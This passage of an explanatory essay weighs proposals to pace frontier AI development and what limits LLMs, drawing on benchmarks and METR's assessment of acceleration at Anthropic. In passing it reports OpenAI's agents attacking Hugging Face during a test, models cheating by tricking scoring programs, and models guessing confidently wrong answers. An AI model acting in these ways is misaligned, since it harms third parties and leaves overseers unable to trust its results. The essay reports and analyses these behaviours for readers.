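To address that danger, his November proposal would make a new frontier model wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve future models, with narrow exceptions for safety work, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). However fast research gets, that would allow at most four to six generations a year, each helping to build the next, and so prevent the ever-shorter cycles of an intelligence explosion. It wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be, or how many copies of an approved model a company could use. Anthropic's own trial wait of 14 days is a much weaker limit, since it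 would allow up to 26 generations a year.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law under which training or use could be blocked if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. But he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

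Only the first of these would disappear if every country joined. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely. Representative Greg Casar also thinks that slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

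### The case against

The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". According to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*, Trump argued that a slowdown would help China and alleged a conspiracy behind the claims that AI was getting out of control.

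Amodei's own figures partly support Trump's argument. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans slowed down, Chinese models would reach any dangerous level of capability at most 6 to 12 months after American ones would have, so the world could not gain the extra year or two he wants. Amodei proposes to slow China down as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and preventing the theft of models. Beijing has reasons to distrust this plan, and Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

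Racing might not preserve the American lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He considers predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific. But he accepts a limited pause. In Business Today's *If you're not confident... don't release it*, he says a company whose development feels uncontrollable should stop, fix the problem and continue. He would leave that decision to each company and says, "We don't need any new laws."

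His rule that companies shouldn't release unsafe products would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects competition to make AI safer. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he said. This is plausible for failures that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. Labs have a weaker incentive to prevent failures that harm another company, or flaws that appear only after a model has helped to train its successor.

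Other critics distrust the people who would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in Freedom Bunker that Amodei had thought about aligning AI but overlooked the need to align the officials with power over it, and that established companies would write the rules. Anthropic, which went public 11 days before the November essay, could benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. That gives Amodei a possible motive, but it doesn't make his estimate of the danger wrong.

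### Who predicts a pause

People who expect a plateau have much less reason to want a pause, since safety researchers would have time to catch up if models stopped improving. Of the three possible futures described in Anthropic's June report, only the one in which progress stalls didn't worry the company. But some reasons for pausing don't depend on AGI. The 2023 letter also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and Gary Marcus signed it a year after arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall.

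Most people who now want a pause expect acceleration, but someone can also expect very fast progress and oppose a pause, either because they want their own country to develop artificial general intelligence first or because they think the danger is small.

Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but they don't include that possibility in their forecasts. The signatories of the 2023, 2025 and July 2026 appeals asked for action without estimating how likely it was. Among those who did make a prediction, Musk expected research to continue at its present speed, and Alberto concluded from the reactions of Trump and Xi that a slowdown would not happen.

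## Is knowledge the binding constraint?

In 2023, Brinkman and Grudin compared LLMs to reptiles because, in their view, both respond quickly and confidently, even when wrong, and neither reflects nor learns. The comparison comes from a 1960s model of the brain, in which mammals and then humans add layers to a reptile's. (Real reptiles do learn, and Brinkman and Grudin acknowledge in a footnote that the brain model is oversimplified.) They granted that an LLM has more built-in knowledge than a reptile, so they didn't think a lack of knowledge kept LLMs at that level.

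The half about reflection is out of date. Reasoning models write out their working, and they often find a mistake in it and try another approach before they answer. Brinkman and Grudin did expect developers to add reflection and memory, but one topic at a time, with one agent reasoning about real estate and another learning about medical care. Reinforcement learning turned out to be more general, and a single model now reasons about both. The half about learning has held up better, because a model still loses what it picks up in a conversation unless other software stores it.

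People disagree about what LLMs still lack. Some think LLMs were short of knowledge and improve as they get more of it. Others think LLMs now know plenty and the binding constraint, the shortage that limits the result, is something else, so more knowledge would change little. Still others think knowledge and reasoning can't be separated, because a model reasons with what it knows.

The best way to choose between these answers would be to change one thing about a model and keep everything else the same, but few published results do that. Most benchmark scores, including those people usually cite as evidence of knowledge, mix several abilities.

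### Tests of breadth and depth

Humanity's Last Exam is a graduate-level test. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions in mathematics, the sciences, computer science and the humanities, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When they released the exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%.

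Those scores are too old to describe current models, and they were hard to interpret even then. An exam made of questions that models have just failed will produce low scores almost regardless of how much the models know. The selection also tends to preserve bad questions. If an expert's official answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the organisers count this as a failure and keep the question, so even a perfect model might score below 100%.

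FrontierMath Tier 4 tests depth in one subject, using research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model solved 98%.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the exam. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error caused the program to reject a correct answer, a perfect solver would still have scored 58% on the old version, so the errors can't explain why the best model scored only 5%. A more important limitation is that the program checks only the final answer, not the argument behind it. Someone also had to choose problems that were worth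 solving and had definite answers.

OpenAI's hundreds of machine-written manuscripts from 2026 address mathematical questions that had no recorded answers. They have no score, and most still need checking by other mathematicians. Some include formal proofs, which a program can verify line by line. Such a check shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and whether the result matters. OpenAI has warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

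Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, it is hard to argue that current models don't know enough mathematics. Their knowledge is also broad. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that they know more languages than any human, although they are still "emerging", not yet "competent", on the scale of AGI levels he discusses.

A lack of knowledge constrained earlier systems. In 2019 Boris Katz complained that voice assistants didn't know how books and boxes behave. LLMs acquired a great deal of this common sense from text, and they can do far more than Siri could.

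The progress in mathematics also supports the view that knowledge and reasoning are inseparable. OpenAI's account of its own models suggests that written-out reasoning became productive only with GPT-4, after a large improvement in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved the reasoning. A model that knew little mathematics would gain little from an hour of thinking, and one that had memorised every textbook would still fail on a new problem if it couldn't reason.

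### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus tried to measure knowledge separately from other abilities. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over many decades by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well on.

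The framework has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
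| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

General knowledge accounts for only one of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, and only one of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. This is good evidence that general knowledge was no longer the main shortage by 2025. It is weaker evidence about expert knowledge, since the test covers what well-educated people usually know. GPT-5's largest gap was in storing long-term memories, where both models scored zero.

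The total depends on a debatable choice, because an ordinary sum lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with methods that penalise uneven performance. In working memory, for example, GPT-5 got 100% of the available marks for text, 50% for combining different media, 25% for images and nothing for sound. The ordinary average is about 44%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is only about 2%. (Strictly, a zero would make it zero, so the calculation must replace zeros with a very small number.)

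Neither average is right for every job. A model doesn't need to recognise a melody to review a contract, so 2% is much too low for that job. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and skill at mathematics wouldn't help it remember what a client said last week.

Using human tests is also risky, because a model may pass one in a different way from a person and then fail at tasks that people who pass can usually do. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this risk by defining tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, and by recommending that testers rephrase questions in case a model has trained on them. Grading still involves judgement, and they accept that other people could reach different totals.

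The project's website gives scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show how newer models would do.

### One breakthrough or 23 constraints

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, thinks ordinary engineering will close most of the remaining gaps. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect that AGI will also need one "standard breakthrough", in long-term memory, on the scale of the first reasoning models. They don't expect it to need a "paradigm shift" on the scale of pretrained Transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs.

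The evidence from vision is fairly persuasive. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Models also did worse than most people on a visual IQ test, but when testers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Both versions required the same reasoning, so the models' main difficulty was seeing the puzzles.

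Khoja and Hiscott are less convincing about physical intuition. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Yann LeCun has long argued that systems need to learn physical intuition from video and other sensory data. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, which may be true but isn't specific to this problem.

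Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Long-term storage is worth ten points, so a model must earn more than half of them to score that high. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) disagrees that one breakthrough might be enough. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to propose 23 constraints on general intelligence, in eight groups. One is symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. An AI researcher may ask whether a model's symbols connect to anything except other symbols, and a lawyer may ask how a system without that connection could be a witness or sign a contract.

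Bakshi began with 30 candidate constraints and kept the 23 that any general intelligence would need, that didn't follow from another constraint, that operated at a distinct level, and that had support from at least two fields. He argues that these 23 can't be reduced to one another. The idea comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that the laws of one science often can't be restated in the terms of a more basic one. Money, for example, can be metal, paper or an electronic record, so an economic law about money can't be rewritten as a law about one kind of physical object. Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in AI design nor scaling alone can produce AGI.

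The conclusion doesn't follow. Two abilities can require different explanations and still improve because of the same change. Grammar, chemistry and contract law each have their own concepts, but pretraining on text improved LLMs at all three. Bakshi might still be right that some of his constraints need separate solutions, but that depends on how AI systems learn, and an argument about the relations between sciences can't settle it. He does offer five predictions with conditions that would refute them, and he allows that some of the constraints may later turn out to be reducible or solvable with existing designs.

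*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, is more cautious than either side. Its writer says that current AI isn't AGI, but that he doesn't know why. He considers memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as possible explanations, and finds them all debatable.

### Learning in unfamiliar settings

Factual knowledge gives little direct help with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules and the goal itself. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model with the same knowledge, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap between them.

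The difference was in the harness, the program that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model reasons about a move, makes it, and can write notes for later. At the next move it sees those notes but not the rest of its earlier reasoning. Some press accounts wrongly say this harness removes all memory. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its earlier reasoning, and software compresses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run with more memory was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

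Keeping earlier reasoning helped more than reasoning more at each move. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

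Memory within the game was therefore a binding constraint on Astra in the standard test. Poor judgement may have been part of the problem, since Astra could write notes but evidently didn't always write down what it would need. The adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, because people playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. The Standard harness is fairer between companies, because it doesn't rely on features that one of them designed.

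Better memory doesn't explain all the progress, however. OpenAI had already found that preserving and compressing reasoning helped its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). But even if those settings had tripled Sol's official score of 7.8%, it would have reached only about 23%, well below what Astra achieved without them. Astra is evidently much better than Sol at working out the rules. ARC Prize observed that Astra represented each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

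A software vendor's claim points in the other direction. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents says its harness raised Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. If independent testers confirmed this on the same private games, it would suggest that older models already had most of the ability needed and mainly lacked the right software around them. The claim needs that confirmation because the vendor has a commercial interest in the idea that harnesses matter.

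### Memory and continual learning

The memory that helped Astra lasts for only one game. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with requests that refer to earlier sessions, such as asking a model to format a balance sheet to a standard that someone explained that week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of the test, which cover forming associations, remembering the gist of events, and recalling exact details. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an assessment by the consultancy Forrester, says that what Astra teaches itself also lasts for only one session.

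Products do offer forms of memory, by putting past conversations into a model's prompt or by storing notes and searching them for relevant passages. Brinkman and Grudin suggested in 2023 that people might keep an autobiography on their own device and attach it to every session, although they wondered how many would bother to write one. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", because they use an ability the model has, reading a long prompt, to make up for one it lacks. They argue that this gets expensive, overloads the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

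The alternative is to change the model's numerical values as it works, which is difficult for at least two reasons. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. And a company usually serves all its customers from copies of the same model, so a change based on one customer's data would affect everyone else and might reveal private information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a small add-on module could store what a model learns while leaving the main network alone. Khoja and Hiscott report that in August 2025 Dario Amodei also mentioned updating a model's values during a conversation and said that many ideas close to existing methods might work.

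People who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau disagree about whether AGI needs such a method, and this is one of their more important disagreements. If notes and long prompts are good enough, developers can improve memory with ordinary software. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that they are, because a compressed record was enough to solve nearly every game. But a game is much shorter than a project at work, and it is easier to tell in a game which details will matter later. If continual learning needs new methods, scaling up current methods could bring many more gains in mathematics while most long jobs still need a person.

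### Learning from few examples

A system is sample-efficient if it can learn from little experience. LLMs are extremely sample-inefficient during pretraining. A person who read or listened to 300 tokens a minute, 16 hours a day, for 20 years would take in about 2 billion tokens. GPT-4's training text was nearly 5,000 times as long.

This comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. GPT-4 learned dozens of languages and parts of almost every profession, which no 20-year-old has done. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and their brains evolved to do this well. But the ratio is so large that a gap probably remains even after allowing for these differences. The gap matters most for skills that people rarely write down, for which there may never be trillions of tokens.

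*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 essay, claims that LLMs have made no progress on data efficiency, continual learning, generalisation or reliability. That claim now looks too strong. Live Science reports that Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on ARC-AGI-3. It therefore learned from less experience than people did within a single game.

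Both findings can be true because an LLM learns in two ways. It learns slowly and permanently during training, but within a prompt it can learn quickly and only temporarily. People's learning can be both quick and lasting. A driver who nearly skids on a wet road learns from it immediately and still drives differently the following year. To be good at continual learning, an LLM would have to permanently retain what it learned within a prompt, so progress on memory might also solve much of the sample efficiency problem.

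The games are also easier to learn from than most of life. They are deterministic, so a move in a given situation always has the same result, and one careful observation can be enough to establish a rule. A salesperson who loses a customer after raising a price can't be sure that the price was the reason. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that sample efficiency may be a mixture of abilities, and asks whether learning to drive, finding the rule in a puzzle, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a mathematical problem are the same skill. Astra's score is strong evidence of how well it learns puzzles, but much weaker evidence of how well it would learn a job.

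### Reliability

A reliable system performs consistently and recognises when it can't answer a question correctly. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, tests the second ability with very specific factual questions that models must answer without the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of them, according to Khoja and Hiscott, while Anthropic's models did so far less often. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 led important benchmarks but still had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't.

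More knowledge reduces the number of questions a model has to guess at, but it doesn't stop the model from guessing at the rest. Suppose two models each know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One guesses at the other 40 and gets 5 right, while the other answers "I don't know" to all 40. If the test counts only correct answers, the first model scores 65 and the second 60, even though the first has also given 35 false answers. Developers who train for the higher score will get a model that guesses, which is worse to work with.

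Small changes in wording can also affect performance. Bakshi describes research on whether LLMs can infer what other people believe. One team found that GPT-4 models performed at or above human level on most standard tests of this ability, while another found that LLMs did substantially worse when testers rephrased the questions or presented them in unfamiliar ways. Newer models may be much less sensitive to such changes, but the results show why one score on a fixed test isn't enough to establish that a model has an ability in the usual sense.

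OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on it, up from 65.7% for Sol, according to Business Standard. This score could mean that Astra always fails the same quarter or so of the tasks, or that it has roughly a one-in-four chance of failing any of them. In the first case, an employer could give those tasks to someone else. The second would be much worse, because a person would have to check everything. Running each task repeatedly would distinguish the two cases, and would tell us more about reliability than a higher average would.

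### Research judgement

Research judgement is the ability to choose a promising question, decide which experiment would help answer it, and recognise when an approach isn't working. It is harder to test than mathematics because there is often no answer to compare with. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, dealt with this by giving AI agents the main research questions of two high-quality unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' authors then graded the results.

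The agents, which used Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the tests predate Astra. The graders had answered the same questions in their own papers, so they may have undervalued a different approach. But they had also spent months on those questions and could see whether an impressive-looking result actually answered them. This gives the method an advantage over submitting machine-written papers for peer review, which is overstretched and partly a matter of luck.

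Lack of knowledge may still be the problem even though the agents had presumably read far more AI papers than any of the graders, because much of what experienced researchers know isn't in the papers. They remember failed experiments that were never published, and they know which results their colleagues don't trust. If judgement consists largely of this kind of knowledge, AI companies could provide some of it by training models on their own records of failed projects. Reinforcement learning on research tasks might provide more, although each attempt can take days and the result may be hard to score.

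### A new employee's first month

Suppose a company hires an analyst, Ana, to prepare its monthly sales report. On her first day, she knows accounting and can use a spreadsheet. An AI agent based on a current LLM has at least as much knowledge of both, and it can read the company's entire handbook within minutes.

In the first week, Ana notices that two totals don't match and asks a colleague. She learns that the Leeds office counts anyone who has bought something in the past year as an active customer, while the head office uses six months. Nobody has written this down. An agent could do the same if it noticed the discrepancy and asked, but an unreliable one might choose a definition and produce a neat but incorrect table.

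In the second week, Ana's manager tells her that refunds belong in the month of the original sale. She makes the correction and doesn't need to be told again. For the agent to do the same, someone has to store the instruction and the software has to find it whenever it is relevant, even if a request mentions "returns" instead of "refunds". This works well for rules that are easy to state, but less well for something like Ana's growing impression that one regional manager's figures are usually optimistic, which comes from a dozen small incidents that didn't seem worth recording.

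The company could record everything. At 300 tokens a minute, a month's 160 hours of reading and conversation come to almost 3 million tokens. The agent could read the whole record before each task, but this would be slow and expensive, and the record would be 12 times as long after a year. Compressing it would help, as it did in ARC-AGI-3, but the software would have to select which details to keep without knowing which ones will matter months later.

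By the fourth week, Ana has realised that the directors use the report mainly to decide where to open new shops, and that it leaves out the figures they need. She suggests a different report. Her knowledge of accounting helped her see the problem, but she also needed to know what the directors were trying to do and to judge that the change was worth proposing.

Doubling what the agent knows about accounting would make almost none of this easier. The agent would still have to learn what "active customer" means in Leeds. That is knowledge too, but it isn't in any public text, and Ana learned it by doing the job. Brinkman and Grudin claim that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. For this kind of work, that is true of what a model can learn in advance, but not of what it has to learn on the job.

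## Is progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

In spring 2026, METR estimated that the best AI model could complete at least half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, which is about a tenth of the time Ana worked in her first month. Three years earlier, the figure was a few minutes. Acceleration means that capability rises faster per year than it did before, and fast growth alone doesn't show that. The argument that acceleration will lead to AGI also depends on AI being a cause of the speed-up, because a speed-up with some other cause could end when that cause does.

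### Time horizons

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, and scores on one aren't directly comparable with scores on its harder replacement. METR gets around this by grading tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model itself may need far less time.

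No single set of tasks suits both GPT-2 and a model that can write complex programs, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One contains 66 small steps from software work, each of which takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

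p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fell slowly as tasks got longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 43% of eight-hour tasks but reach 90% success only on tasks shorter than seven minutes. It could therefore do some tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but an employer could safely leave it only shorter ones.

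METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that the revised trend since 2024 was much faster. Most later estimates of the doubling time were around four months. The estimated horizon rose from about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and then to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

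*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the trend would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. This is close to Ord's argument, but METR's test can no longer show whether the prediction was right. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because the test has too few tasks that long. The shortage was already a problem for Opus 4.5, whose range of plausible horizons extended beyond 20 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work.

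Models also sometimes cheat by tricking the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR's *Featured Research* describes a dataset of such behaviour. The measured horizon will be too long if testers count these runs as successes, but it may be too short if they count them as failures, because the model might have managed the task without cheating.

Even when an AI passes a test without cheating, its solution may be less useful than the score suggests. SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark in which a program tests each solution. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed. The agents that wrote them date from before March 2026, but any automatically scored test still has the same problem.

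### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from METR's test of Mythos Preview in March 2026, a model would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027 at the faster rate or spring 2028 at the slower one.

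The doubling time matters much more than the starting point. METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. That is at most a third of a doubling, so it would delay the result by one or two months.

Neither date is a forecast of AGI. At a one-month horizon, a model would still fail half of the month-long tasks. If its horizon at 80% success were still 11 times shorter than at 50%, as it was for Opus 4.5, reaching 80% on those tasks would take another 3.4 doublings, or 14 to 24 months. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, whereas Ana spent much of the month finding out what the company wanted, which a system would have to do to count as AGI under any definition.

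Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had misread METR's research as predicting AGI within five years, when it was mostly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR later examined nine benchmarks in fields including science, robotics and self-driving, and found rates of improvement broadly similar to its original seven-month doubling. This suggests that the trend isn't limited to software, though two fields can improve at the same rate while one remains years behind the other.

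The extrapolation could also underestimate the pace of progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. A system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may already have most of the skills it needs to work for several months. If so, later doublings would take less time than earlier ones.

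### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works more like a chess rating. Epoch AI uses models' scores on dozens of benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability is well above a benchmark's difficulty should score near 100%, and one whose ability is well below it should score near zero. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can put them all on one scale even if no two were tested on exactly the same set.

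The index's units are arbitrary. If the top score rises by 15 points one year and 30 the next, progress on the index has doubled, but usefulness hasn't necessarily grown twice as fast. The index also becomes less precise for the highest-scoring models when benchmarks saturate. Like METR's test, it consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight lines and several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then tested how well each fit predicted results it had not used. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. In 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise almost twice as fast as before, at about 15 points a year. It then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about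 16 points a year.

The public record therefore shows one clear speed-up around 2024, followed by steady progress at the new rate. It contains little evidence that AI was the cause. People found a new way to train models, and AI was doing little of the work of AI research in 2024.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Public records leave out models that companies use internally before release or never release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest look at these models by any outside group. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, the efficiency of training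 methods, compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR relies on donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised by a speedup as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

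According to METR, this is surprising because a company needs more and more research and compute to maintain its pace as discoveries get harder. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must have sped up enough to double the rate of progress. METR had to rely on its own judgment to identify what that was.

Bot Mutiny reports that the central estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analysis choices, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the first case, the baseline rate would be too low. If the true earlier rate was, say, a quarter higher, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

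A few models can also change the estimate a lot. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated for Mythos Preview that progress was 1.86 times as fast if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview alone accounted for most of the difference. METR had more models to analyze in the autumn, including three unreleased ones whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the newer internal models rule this out. Infobae notes that including models Anthropic had not yet released also explains why METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published shortly before.

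Anthropic's index may also emphasise different skills. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch AI's public index, but his best guess is that it contains more coding and agent tasks and gives less weight to advanced mathematics. Coding is probably more relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research. But Anthropic's employees rely heavily on coding agents, so they have a strong reason to train for these skills, and a doubling there needn't extend to other work. METR says its finding may not hold for broader or less clearly specified tasks.

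### What outsiders can't check

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

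In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and increase the risks that worry METR. He promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". The report could explain METR's result better, but it wouldn't be independent.

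*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what redaction can hide. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

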